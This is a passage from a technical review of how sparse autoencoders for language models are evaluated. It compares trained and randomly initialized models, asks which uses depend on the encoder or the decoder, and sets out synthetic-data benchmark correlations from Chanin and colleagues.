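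In the later layers, the entropy is about seven times higher for the trained model than for the random ones. The lowest value for the trained model (0.414) is above the highest for either random model (0.156). The random models' latents nevertheless have fuzzing scores about 0.1 higher. With so few latents, this difference is only suggestive, but it makes sense if latents that are simple to describe score higher. Someone choosing between autoencoders by this score alone might prefer the one trained on a random model.

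*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) found a similar change with depth in a much larger sample. Among 3.5 million latents from five models, those that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants are concentrated in layer 0. In the random Pythia models, such latents are still common near the last layer.

Entropy alone cannot identify abstract latents, because the noise control scores as high as the trained model's later layers. High entropy is informative when combined with a high interpretation score. Six of the 16 trained latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a fuzzing score above 0.75. None of the 32 latents from the two random models meet both thresholds, nor do any from the noise control. One of the six, at layer 16, fires on numbers in European postal addresses, such as the 4 in "Hallenbadweg 4". It appears to respond to the number's role in the address rather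 than to a particular digit.

The measure can also miss abstraction because it counts tokens and ignores their context. A latent at layer 8 of the trained model appears to fire on line breaks in works of fiction. Its entropy is only 0.097 because a line break is nearly always the same token, but recognising fiction requires the surrounding text.

Some of the descriptions are doubtful. A latent at layer 16 of the fully random model fires on the letters "cou" in the French "parcourez" and the English "couple". Its description is "polite expressions of gratitude", yet its fuzzing score is 0.946. The appendix may pair the wrong description with these examples. Or the judge may be able to succeed without an accurate description, for instance by using the fact that the same fragment is highlighted in several passages. If the second explanation is right, fuzzing gives single-token latents a further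 advantage.

### Tests that separate trained models from random ones

Bricken and colleagues had already tried the control in 2023 on a one-layer transformer. When they randomised its weights, they found many latents for single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could find no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. However, their automated scores were similar with trained and random weights, possibly because of the single-token latents.

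A clearer separation comes from testing for properties that the current token does not reveal. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used small transformers that predict moves in chess and Othello. The input lists only the moves, so a model has to work out where the pieces are. The researchers knew the true positions and could use two scores:

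- Coverage takes each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, and finds the latent that detects it best. The score is the average of these latents' F1 scores.
- Board reconstruction first finds latents that indicate a property with at least 95 percent precision on a training set of games. It then uses them to predict the whole board in new games, and the score is the F1 of those predictions.

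| Game and score | Trained model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.08 |

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) reports an even sharper contrast in ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. It compares latents with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, an annotated protein database, and counts a match when the F1 score exceeds 0.5. Autoencoders on the trained model had up to 2,548 matching latents per layer. Those on a model with shuffled weights had none, although hundreds of their latents were still strongly associated with individual amino acid types. The random protein model thus preserved the identity of its tokens, as the random Pythia models did, but its latents did not detect binding sites or other larger structures.

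The board-game and protein scores depend only on when latents fire, so permuting the decoder would not change them. An encoder-only test can therefore detect that a language model has learned nothing, even though it cannot detect that latents have been paired with the wrong decoder directions. The test needs labels for something the model had to compute, and researchers seldom know in advance what that would be for ordinary text.

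Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid labels by looking at how latents affect one another. They train one autoencoder on the input of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and another on its output. They then calculate the Jacobian, a table of how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly:

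Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output latent i) / ∂(input latent j)

With 32 active latents on each side, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be nonzero for a given token. If most of these are close to zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, which makes the computation easier to follow. In Pythia-410m, the trained model had fewer large entries than the randomised one. The difference was fairly small for ordinary autoencoders but larger when the training loss penalised large entries.

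Farnik and colleagues counted entries above fixed thresholds, so a difference in overall scale between the Jacobians of the trained and random models could affect the comparison. The penalty reduced the number of large entries much more in the trained model than in the random one, which is stronger evidence. The method covers only one MLP at a time, but unlike automated interpretation, it measures a property of the computation.

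### Structure in the text and learned computation

The "vegetables" latent describes the text correctly even in a random model. It can also be a correct finding in a trained model, which has to represent the current token too. But it is weak evidence about learned computation, because it would probably have appeared without any training.

The two autoencoders can also have similar average scores without having found similar latents. The latent for numbers in addresses and the one for the fragment in "commuter" both score above 0.9, although only the first seems to need context. The control therefore does not show how much of a trained model's score comes from learned features. Subtracting the random model's score would not show this either, because training can replace latents that are easy to describe with more abstract ones that score lower.

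The paper's own framing moved in this direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, the first version from January 2025, concluded that latents from random and trained models were about equally interpretable, as measured by automated interpretation. It already suggested that the evaluations might not capture how abstract the latents are. The version published at ICLR 2026 mentions the metrics in its title and limits the claim to "many settings". It calls common metrics useful but insufficient, and recommends routine comparisons with randomised models and specific measures of abstractness.

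The change resembles the one Korznikov and colleagues made to their conclusion about frozen baselines, and the narrower claim again fits the evidence better. Even the new title is a little too broad. The average interpretation scores fail to distinguish the models, but when Heap and colleagues plot each latent's score against its entropy, the trained model has a group of varied but predictable latents that the random models lack.

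## What does a test that ignores the decoder miss?

The board-game and protein tests show that a test can ignore the decoder and still be useful for some purposes. But researchers also use sparse autoencoders to change a model's behaviour and to explain how it arrives at an output, and these uses depend on the decoder directions.

For this reason, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats each latent as a pair of vectors, one from the encoder and one from the decoder, either of which could be meaningful without the other.

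### Which weights each use depends on

In this table, wᵢ is latent i's row of the encoder matrix, dᵢ is its decoder direction and zᵢ is its activation:

| Use | What the researcher computes | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | zᵢ | Encoder |
| Steering along a direction | x + αdᵢ | Decoder direction |
| Ablating a latent | x − zᵢdᵢ | Pairing |
| Reconstructing activations | Σ zᵢdᵢ + b_dec | Pairing |
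| Tracing a circuit | zᵢ(wⱼ · dᵢ) | Pairing |

Steering means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations, for example to make a model write in French. The addition involves only the decoder, but the researcher first has to choose a latent. If they choose one because it fires on French text, they are relying on each latent's encoder and decoder directions being correctly paired, and with a permuted decoder they would add a direction unrelated to French. Permuting the decoder does no harm if they instead choose by checking which output tokens each direction promotes, because the same directions are still available.

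Circuit analysis traces how latents in one layer affect latents in later layers. When latent i fires, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. If we ignore what the layers in between do to this vector, it changes the input of a later latent j by zᵢ(wⱼ · dᵢ). To trace the effects of latent j in turn, the researcher also needs its decoder direction, dⱼ. If dⱼ is wrong, the analysis connects the causes of one latent's firing to the effects of another.

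Because an encoder-only score is the same for every decoder, it can support a claim only if the claim would still be true after someone replaced the decoder with random numbers. Such claims include:

- A latent fires on French text and seldom on other text.
- Five latents are enough to classify news topics with a given accuracy.
- A written description predicts when a latent fires.

A test that ignores the decoder cannot show that adding a latent's direction makes the model write French, that removing the latent stops it from doing so, or that the model uses the latent to predict the next word. Someone who only wants to detect a concept doesn't need to know any of this. The method for matching mathematical symbols described earlier never uses the decoder, so an encoder-only score measures the part of the autoencoder that the method relies on.

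### Swapping the encoder and the decoder separately

The ninefold rise in influential latents that Sarkar and Deka found with a random encoder comes from an experiment in which they damaged the encoder and the decoder separately. They used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran 200 prompts through the model. They estimated each latent's influence on the output as

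influence of latent i = average of |zᵢ · ∂L/∂zᵢ|

Here L is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The derivative gives the effect of a small change in the latent, and multiplying it by zᵢ approximates the effect of removing the latent. This avoids running the model separately for each latent. On a sample of 1,000 latents, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.838 with the effects of actual interventions.

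A latent counts as causal if its influence exceeds a fixed threshold. Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that 2 percent of the trained autoencoder's latents would pass, which makes its count of 328 a matter of definition. They then applied the same threshold to three controls:

| Encoder | Decoder | Causal latents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 328 |
| Trained | Random | 225 |
| Trained | Shuffled | 170 |
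| Random | Trained | 3,040 |

An encoder-only score would be the same in the first three rows, but the count falls by 31 percent with a random decoder and by 48 percent with a shuffled one, because the derivative depends on the decoder. If g is the gradient of L with respect to the activation vector, then ∂L/∂zᵢ = dᵢ · g, and the influence is the average of |zᵢ(dᵢ · g)|.

The count is still a rough measure of the pairing, because just over half of it remains after the shuffle. A latent that fires strongly can pass the threshold with a wrong direction if the output is sensitive to that direction.

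The shuffled decoder also scores surprisingly lower than the random one, although it keeps every learned direction. If latents passed the threshold independently, chance would typically move each count by about 14, so the gap of 55 is probably real. It may arise because random directions all affect the output about equally, while many learned directions affect it very little. A shuffle could assign those weak directions to the latents that fire most.

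Sarkar and Deka say the random encoder's count is high because it activates nearly all the latents, each of which then acts through a meaningful decoder direction. But they report that 15,973 of the trained autoencoder's latents fire at least occasionally, compared with 16,367 for the random encoder, and that 2.5 percent difference is far too small to explain the result. Bad reconstruction is also unlikely to explain it, because the shuffled decoder reconstructs badly too, and its count falls.

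The more likely cause is that random weights tend to make latents less sparse, as described earlier. Suppose |dᵢ · g| is 0.001 for two latents. One has a trained encoder and fires on 1 percent of tokens at strength 10, so its average influence is 0.01 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The other has a random encoder and fires on half of all tokens at strength 2, so its average influence is 0.5 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.001. The random latent scores ten times higher only because it fires so much more often, so a high count doesn't indicate quality.

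Sarkar and Deka's synthetic experiment supports this reading. They trained autoencoders on data with 50 known causal directions. In all 24 runs, no decoder direction reached a cosine similarity of 0.3 with any of them. They concluded that the count measures activation combined with the effect of the decoder direction, and that it does not recover the causal directions.

They also asked a language model to rate the coherence of 40 latents from 1 to 5. The 20 most influential latents averaged 0.15 points lower than the other 20. This small sample provides no evidence that latents with a clear meaning have more influence on the output.

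### Shuffling which latent gets which value

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, tested whether reconstruction depends on the pairing or only on having the right number of active latents with the right values. They used existing autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B:

1. They encoded short passages of web text and kept the 64 largest latent values for each token.
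2. They drew one random permutation of the latents and used it for every input. If the permutation sent latent 7 to latent 912, the value of latent 7 always went to latent 912.
3. They decoded the result, put it back into the language model, and measured how far the model's prediction loss moved from its original value.

This has the same effect on the reconstruction as permuting the decoder. The number and values of the active latents do not change, so neither can explain a difference in the loss.

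Before the shuffle, the reconstructions raised the average loss by about 0.2 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2B and 0.9 for Llama-3-8B. After the shuffle, the loss rose further in all three models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call this further increase substantial and show it in a chart, but don't state its size.

If shuffling a sparse autoencoder's decoder ruins its reconstructions, that does not mean its latents are interpretable, because an autoencoder with meaningless latents could be just as sensitive to the shuffle. For example, shuffling a decoder whose directions were frozen at random values would ruin the reconstructions too.

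Undamaged autoencoders can also reconstruct badly. At layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoder raised the loss from 5.3 to 15.7 bits, and the model's top prediction stayed the same for only 0.8 percent of tokens. At layer 30, the loss was 6.2 bits and 67 percent of top predictions stayed the same. Keeping only 64 latents may account for some of the poor reconstruction, since these autoencoders normally use 192. Even so, the layer 4 latents could detect concepts well and still be useless for running the model, and an encoder-only score would not reveal that problem.

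### Descriptions of what a latent does

To judge descriptions of latents, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine three scores that depend only on activations with one that tests the latent's effect on what the model writes. The first three work as follows:

- Clarity measures whether new text written from the description activates the latent more than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness measures whether natural text that contains the described concept activates the latent more than other text.
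- Purity measures whether the latent's strongest activations are limited to that concept.

The fourth score, faithfulness, requires the decoder. The evaluator finds the latent's maximum activation in a large text collection, then has the language model continue random passages while the latent is held at various multiples of that value. Another language model judges whether each continuation contains the described concept. The score is

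faithfulness = max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R lists the share of continuations that contain the concept at each multiple, and R₀ is the share when the latent is set to zero. If the concept appears in 4 percent of continuations at zero and in 52 percent at the most effective multiple, faithfulness is (0.52 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04) = 0.5.

Of the four scores, only faithfulness could reveal a permuted decoder, because the description would come from one latent's activations and the decoder direction from another. The faithfulness formula is biased upward because it takes the best result over several multiples and replaces negative values with zero, so a latent with no effect can score slightly above zero by chance.

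Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a description meant for steering should come from the latent's effect on the output. One of their methods multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then bases the description on the tokens that the direction promotes most.

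They tested descriptions on both the inputs that activate a latent and the outputs it causes. Combining activation-based and output-based methods worked best on both tests. The output-based description was often a more abstract version of the activation-based one, so the two often differed mainly in breadth. In some cases, though, the two together gave a meaning that neither gave alone.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines two latents in an autoencoder for Pythia-160M that show a sharper mismatch between activations and decoder directions. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but only 7 times together, so they would look unrelated from their activations alone. However, their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74.

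Zhang and Wang added each direction, scaled to the same length, to 18 prompts on which neither latent was active. Both directions made the model more likely to write "aim", raising that token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by an average of 0.556 and 0.611, respectively. Their effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.943. Nothing about "the" or "whose" suggests this effect. A researcher who ablated only one of the latents would leave most of the other's contribution in place.

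Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. The example is a single pair, but in their wider sample, 21.5 percent of latent pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions.

Liu and Deng compared the encoder and decoder sides of latents on a larger scale. For each latent, they listed the ten input tokens that best match its encoder vector and the ten output tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. They then checked whether each list was coherent, that is, whether its tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and whether a few tokens dominated the scores.

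In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the input lists were often coherent but the output lists almost never were. Almost no input lists were coherent beyond about the first third of the model, while more than half of the output lists were coherent by the final layer. A latent in an early layer can therefore have a clear trigger without promoting any recognisable group of words. Part of the contrast arises because Llama uses separate matrices for input and output tokens, so even identical encoder and decoder vectors could produce different lists. Gemma-2 uses one matrix for both, and its input and output lists were coherent at similar rates.

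A latent can also have effects that are not evident from the output tokens. Liu and Deng found latents whose directions mainly affect attention, the mechanism by which a layer moves information between tokens. Setting these latents to zero changed attention more than removing other latents with equally long decoder vectors. The median ratio was at least 43 for latents that affect queries, which help determine where a token attends, and at least 9 for latents that affect keys, which help determine which tokens receive attention. A latent with a faithfulness score of zero may therefore still have an effect that does not appear as a concept in the text.

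### The angle between encoder and decoder vectors

A latent's encoder and decoder vectors don't always point the same way, which limits how much we can learn about one by testing the other. Zhang and Wang measured the angle between them in more than 600 autoencoders and found typical values of 24 to 50 degrees (cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.64). They consider this gap natural and harmless.

A small example shows that they can be right. Suppose that two features have the directions

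d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

and that the decoder has learned both exactly. If the encoder used d₁ to detect feature 1, an input containing only feature 2 would give a false reading of 0.6. The encoder can avoid this by using w₁ = (1, −0.75), because

w₁ · d₁ = 1 and w₁ · d₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

The encoder vector w₁ is 37 degrees away from the decoder vector d₁, yet it works better than an exact match would. A large dictionary cannot cancel all its overlaps this way, but reducing them still helps training.

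Zhang and Wang explain the gap differently. Activation vectors cluster around their mean, so a latent whose encoder vector pointed towards the mean would fire on nearly every input. They report that encoder vectors are typically 88 to 93 degrees from the mean. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any random direction is within a few degrees of perpendicular to the mean. The encoder's offset can also cancel the constant part of the input. Interference between features, as in the example, seems to explain the gap better.

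The normal gap between encoder and decoder vectors is also much smaller than the one a shuffle creates. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports that the cosine similarities between these vectors fall into two well-separated groups, and excludes latents below 0.1 as collapsed or badly aligned. Permuting the decoder would bring nearly all the similarities close to zero, so a researcher could detect the shuffle from the weights alone. A high similarity is weaker evidence that training has found a real feature, because developers often initialize the encoder and decoder as transposes of each other, which makes the similarity exactly 1 before training.

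A test that uses only the decoder can miss failures in the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents whose decoder directions match a target feature but which almost never activate when the feature is present, because only a few latents can be active at once and others are selected instead. Comparing directions would count such a feature as found, although ablating its latent would usually do nothing. The paper argues that only an intervention can expose the problem, but researchers who know when the feature is present could also check whether the latent fires.

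### Whether another seed gives the same directions

Researchers sometimes make the stronger claim that a latent's direction is the one the language model uses for a concept. Sparse probing and autointerp cannot test this claim either. One indirect check is whether the direction reappears in an autoencoder trained with a different seed, as in the comparisons described earlier.

The similarity between two decoders has to be compared with what chance would produce. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best chance match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09, as calculated earlier. In 64 dimensions, it is nearly 0.5. An average similarity of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence of agreement for Gemma-2-2B but almost none for a 64-dimensional network.

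*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026 workshop) compares every agreement score with the score for random dictionaries. When compute limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5 percent of the random value. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement in when latents fired and in what they did improved more slowly. The paper recommends reporting all these measures together. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, also compares decoders with random dictionaries and reports activation agreement separately.

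Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. A latent had a strict match if its encoder and decoder vectors were both similar to those of a latent in the 500-million-token version. In BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Sparse-probing accuracy was already close to the 500-million-token result after 5 million tokens.

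Reconstruction and TPP both use the decoder, but they miss this difference too, as encoder-only scores do. Both were close to their final values early on. A benchmark that tests one autoencoder at a time, whichever weights it uses, cannot detect that two equally good autoencoders have divided the activations into different latents.

Poor agreement between individual latents does not mean the decoder is arbitrary. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the variation to the encoder and decoder being free to move independently, and limits that freedom by requiring wᵢ · dᵢ = 1 for every latent.

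*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that the latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction and together span much the same subspaces each time. A researcher might therefore be justified in saying that the model uses a certain subspace, even if no single direction in it reappears across seeds.

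## Can a test that ignores the decoder still rank sparse autoencoders correctly?

Comparing autoencoders trained with different seeds shows whether they found the same directions, but not whether those directions are the right ones. Checking that requires data with known features. Researchers can also use such data to test whether a benchmark ranks better autoencoders above worse ones. An encoder-only benchmark could rank them correctly without measuring the decoder, provided that autoencoders with good encoders usually have good decoders too.

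### Data with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes SynthSAEBench-16k, the generator on which Chanin built his oracle. It has 16,384 nearly random feature directions in 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. The researchers estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

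The generator builds each activation vector in four steps:

1. It draws the set of active features. Each feature has its own probability, from 0.4 for the most common down to 0.0005 for the rarest, and there are weak correlations between features.
2. It applies a hierarchy. A "golden retriever" feature can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
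3. It draws a strength for each active feature, typically 4 to 5, and scales each child's strength with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector.

Each vector contains 34 active features on average. The hierarchy covers 10,880 features in 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.

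The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because language models probably also have more features than any autoencoder has latents. Chanin assumes that an autoencoder of this size learns roughly the first 4,096 features, which are also the most frequent. These in-dictionary features include the top three levels of every tree and 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the bottom level. The other 12,288 features are out-of-dictionary.

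### Two measures of quality

The first measure, GT-MCC, is the mean correlation coefficient introduced earlier (GT stands for ground truth). It pairs each latent with a different feature so as to make the total similarity as large as possible:

GT-MCC = average of |dⱼ · fᵢ|

Here dⱼ is a latent's decoder direction and fᵢ is its partner's direction, both of length 1. A decoder with random directions would score roughly 0.15.

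The second measure, GT-F1, compares when a latent fires with when its feature is active. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GT-F1 is the average over all latents.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has two latents. Latent 1 fires exactly when feature A is active, and its decoder direction is A's. Latent 2 does the same for feature B, and A and B never occur together. Both measures equal 1. Shuffling the decoder by swapping the two directions leaves GT-MCC at 1, because latent 1 now pairs with B and latent 2 with A.

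The effect on GT-F1 depends on how the evaluator matches latents to features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature whose direction is closest to the latent's decoder direction. After the swap, they would compare latent 1's firing with the presence of B, and F1 would fall from 1 to 0. In a larger autoencoder, a shuffle would match most latents with unrelated features. If a latent and an unrelated feature are each active on 1 percent of inputs, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.01. Under this rule, GT-F1 is a strong test of the encoder-decoder pairing.

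Chanin instead writes that GT-F1 uses the "best-correlated" feature, which could also mean the feature whose presence best matches when the latent fires. Latent 1 would then keep feature A as its partner, and F1 would stay at 1. The earlier statement that permuting the decoder leaves F1 unchanged is true only if features are matched this way.

### Ranking 35 autoencoders

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this data, using five architectures at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. He then built synthetic versions of three benchmarks. He could not include autointerp, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

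Sparse probing uses 92 yes-or-no tasks. The simplest is to decide whether a certain feature is active. Others involve combinations, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", because a concept that people recognise may correspond to several features in the model. TPP replaces professions with 60 groups of four sibling features, since siblings cannot be active together. Each SCR task pairs a target feature with a spurious one from a different tree and trains the biased classifier on data where the two always occur together.

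Tasks on out-of-dictionary features, which the autoencoder has not learned, are negative controls. A probe for golden retrievers may still do well by using a latent for "dog", which fires on every golden retriever and on few other inputs. But the autoencoder's score on these tasks should not depend much on how well it has learned other features.

The next table gives Spearman correlations between rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The last column converts the correlation with GT-MCC into the share of autoencoder pairs that the benchmark would rank correctly, assuming roughly normal scores.

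| Benchmark and tasks | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 | Pairs in GT-MCC order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing (k = 16), single in-dictionary features | +0.49 | −0.22 | 67% |
| Probing (k = 16), in-dictionary combinations | +0.87 | +0.51 | 84% |
| Probing (k = 16), mixed combinations | +0.82 | +0.46 | 81% |
| TPP (N = 10), in-dictionary | −0.03 | −0.69 | 49% |
| TPP (N = 500), in-dictionary | +0.60 | −0.49 | 71% |
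| SCR (N = 10) | +0.65 | +0.41 | 73% |
| SCR (N = 500) | −0.64 | −0.42 | 27% |

Sparse probing therefore ranks these autoencoders fairly well by decoder quality, although it tests only the encoder. On the negative controls, its correlation with GT-MCC is much weaker, at +0.19 for single features and −0.22 for combinations. With 35 autoencoders, neither value is clearly different from zero.

The real benchmark uses 1, 2 or 5 latents instead of 16. With 1 or 4 latents, the correlations on in-dictionary and mixed tasks range from +0.48 to +0.76, so a typical sparse-probing score probably ranks autoencoders less accurately than the table's best figures suggest.

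The correlation for single features is lowest at k = 16 because the task is too easy. Almost every trained autoencoder is more than 99 percent accurate, so most differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though their GT-MCC values range from 0.56 to 0.79. With 3,000 test examples, sampling error alone is about 0.2 points on a single task, although averaging over tasks reduces it. Combinations of features are harder to classify, so the autoencoders' accuracy can vary more.

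Chanin counts a benchmark as successful if it tracks either measure of quality. This rule is lenient because the two measures often disagree. As L0 rises, GT-MCC rises gently or levels off, whereas GT-F1 steadily falls for four of the five architectures. Someone choosing an L0 would reach opposite conclusions from the two measures, so a benchmark has no single correct ranking of L0 values to match.

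### How training links the encoder and the decoder

The likely reason for sparse probing's success is that the encoder and decoder learn together. The training loss shows how. Let rᵢ be the part of the activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained. If the encoder is held fixed, the direction that minimises the squared error for latent i is proportional to

dᵢ ∝ average of zᵢrᵢ

A latent's decoder direction is a weighted average of what the other latents leave unexplained on the inputs where it fires, so a poor encoder also makes the decoder worse. If the latent fires only when feature A is active, it learns A's direction. If 20 percent of its firings are instead on an unrelated feature B, at the same strength, it learns 0.8A + 0.2B, which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with A. If half of them are on B, the similarity drops to 0.71.

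The same formula explains why the decoder tolerates some encoder errors. Firing on a few wrong inputs barely changes the latent's decoder direction, and missing half of A's appearances doesn't change it at all in this example. Sparse probing also tolerates extra firing, because the probe learns its own threshold for each latent. Chanin uses this to explain why sparse probing agrees better with GT-MCC than with GT-F1, which penalises every extra firing.

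The decoder also affects the encoder. Training increases zᵢ when the remaining error points along dᵢ, so a latent with the wrong direction learns to fire on the wrong inputs. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a bad decoder limits the code by keeping the decoders of trained autoencoders and replacing the encoders with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code separately for each input. On synthetic data, this hardly improved the recovery of the true features, but FISTA recovered them almost perfectly when given the true directions. A test of the code can therefore indirectly reveal a poor decoder.

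The link may look stronger across these 35 autoencoders than it usually is, for two reasons. First, seven of them use the Matching Pursuit architecture, which has no separate encoder. It computes the code from the decoder directions by repeatedly choosing the direction that best fits what remains of the input and subtracting its contribution. Sparse probing therefore depends on the decoder for these seven, and shuffling the directions would only rename the latents. Second, the correlations pool all seven values of L0. GT-MCC tends to rise with L0, and a probe may also do better when more latents are active, so part of the agreement could come from L0 instead of quality.

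The link also holds only for autoencoders whose parts have trained together. Permuting the decoder after training breaks the link without changing the sparse-probing score. The autoencoder with a frozen decoder is a less artificial case. Its decoder directions were random, yet it scored fairly close to the fully trained one on sparse probing. Sparse probing can therefore help compare ordinary training runs, but it can't be used to judge a new method that changes how the decoder learns unless other evidence shows that the decoder directions are still good.

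GT-MCC also fails to detect a mismatch between encoder and decoder, so a high correlation with it does not show that a benchmark measures the pairing. Including a permuted decoder in the correlation would count against a benchmark that detects the damage, because the control's GT-MCC would be as high as the original's while its SCR score should collapse, as it did on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin avoids this problem by leaving the degraded controls and the oracle out of his main correlations.

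### A perfect autoencoder that loses to trained ones

Both SCR and TPP depend on the decoder, but neither ranks the autoencoders more reliably than sparse probing. At its usual setting of N = 10, SCR has a correlation of +0.65 with GT-MCC. With 35 autoencoders, the uncertainty is about 0.2 either way, so this is similar to sparse probing's +0.49 on single features. SCR also ranks the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, even though the oracle is perfect on every in-dictionary feature.

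One possible reason is that the oracle covers only a quarter of the features. Suppose the spurious feature is "dog" and some breeds are outside the oracle's dictionary. The biased classifier can learn to use those breeds as evidence for "dog". When the evaluator removes the oracle's "dog" latent, the breed directions remain in the activation vector, and the classifier can still use them.

A trained autoencoder may remove some of this evidence by accident. If golden retrievers make up 30 percent of dogs and have no latent of their own, the formula above gives the "dog" latent a direction proportional to "dog" + 0.3 × "golden retriever", assuming equal strengths. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true "dog" direction, and removing it also removes part of the "golden retriever" direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing hedging and expect it whenever an autoencoder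 has too few latents. An autoencoder with less accurate directions could therefore score higher on SCR, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

At larger N, SCR tends to rank better autoencoders below worse ones. Its correlation with GT-MCC is −0.31 at N = 50 and −0.64 at N = 500. Removing 500 latents removes an eighth of the dictionary, and those latents can easily include ones for the target feature. An autoencoder that represents the target with a single latent then loses it completely, while one that spreads it over many latents may keep enough for the classifier to work. This could explain the reversal, but the published correlations do not test it.

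At its usual setting, TPP has almost no correlation with GT-MCC (−0.03) and a strong negative correlation with GT-F1 (−0.69). It also fails its negative control. Its correlation with GT-MCC on out-of-dictionary groups should be zero, but it is +0.42, and +0.71 at N = 500. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to the mixing of in-dictionary and out-of-dictionary features.

A benchmark can therefore depend on the pairing of encoder and decoder and still rank autoencoders badly. When all the decoders are intact, other differences determine the ranking, such as how many latents share a feature and how many of those latents the evaluator removes.

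### How far the results depend on the data

Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the data. In one, all features are active half as often, in another they are active 1.5 times as often, and in the third their strengths vary 2.5 times as much. For each variant, he trained five new autoencoders and added the three degraded controls and the oracle.

Sparse probing's correlation with GT-MCC on single out-of-dictionary features was +0.23 on the original data and +0.13 with rarer features, but +0.73 with more frequent features and +0.67 with more variable strengths. The negative control therefore works only on some data. Chanin explains that when out-of-dictionary features are common enough, a probe can detect them through related in-dictionary latents. This fits the result with more frequent features, but more variable strengths do not raise the firing rates, so that result needs another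 explanation.

These correlations also include the controls and the oracle, unlike those in the table. Random autoencoders tend to score low on everything and the oracle high, which can produce a strong correlation even if the benchmark cannot separate the trained autoencoders from each other.

For SCR at N = 10, the correlation among the five trained autoencoders was +0.90 on the data with more variable strengths and −0.10 on the data with more frequent features. Chanin considers this difference too large to be explained by noise in the choice of tasks. But a correlation based on only five autoencoders is very uncertain. If the true value were +0.65, the correlation measured on the original data, a result of −0.10 or lower would still occur about one time in ten. SCR's ranking may depend on the data, but more autoencoders would be needed to establish this.

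SCR also depends on how the evaluator trains the classifier. In a separate comparison on the original data, with controls and the oracle included, raising the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with GT-MCC from +0.79 to +0.54.

Synthetic data may not resemble a real model's activations. It is generated as if every feature were a single direction, and nobody knows how many features a real model has, how often they occur, or how much they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat success on synthetic data as a minimum requirement. An autoencoder that fails on data designed to suit it is unlikely to succeed on a language model, but one that passes may still fail there.

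### Good reconstruction with few true features

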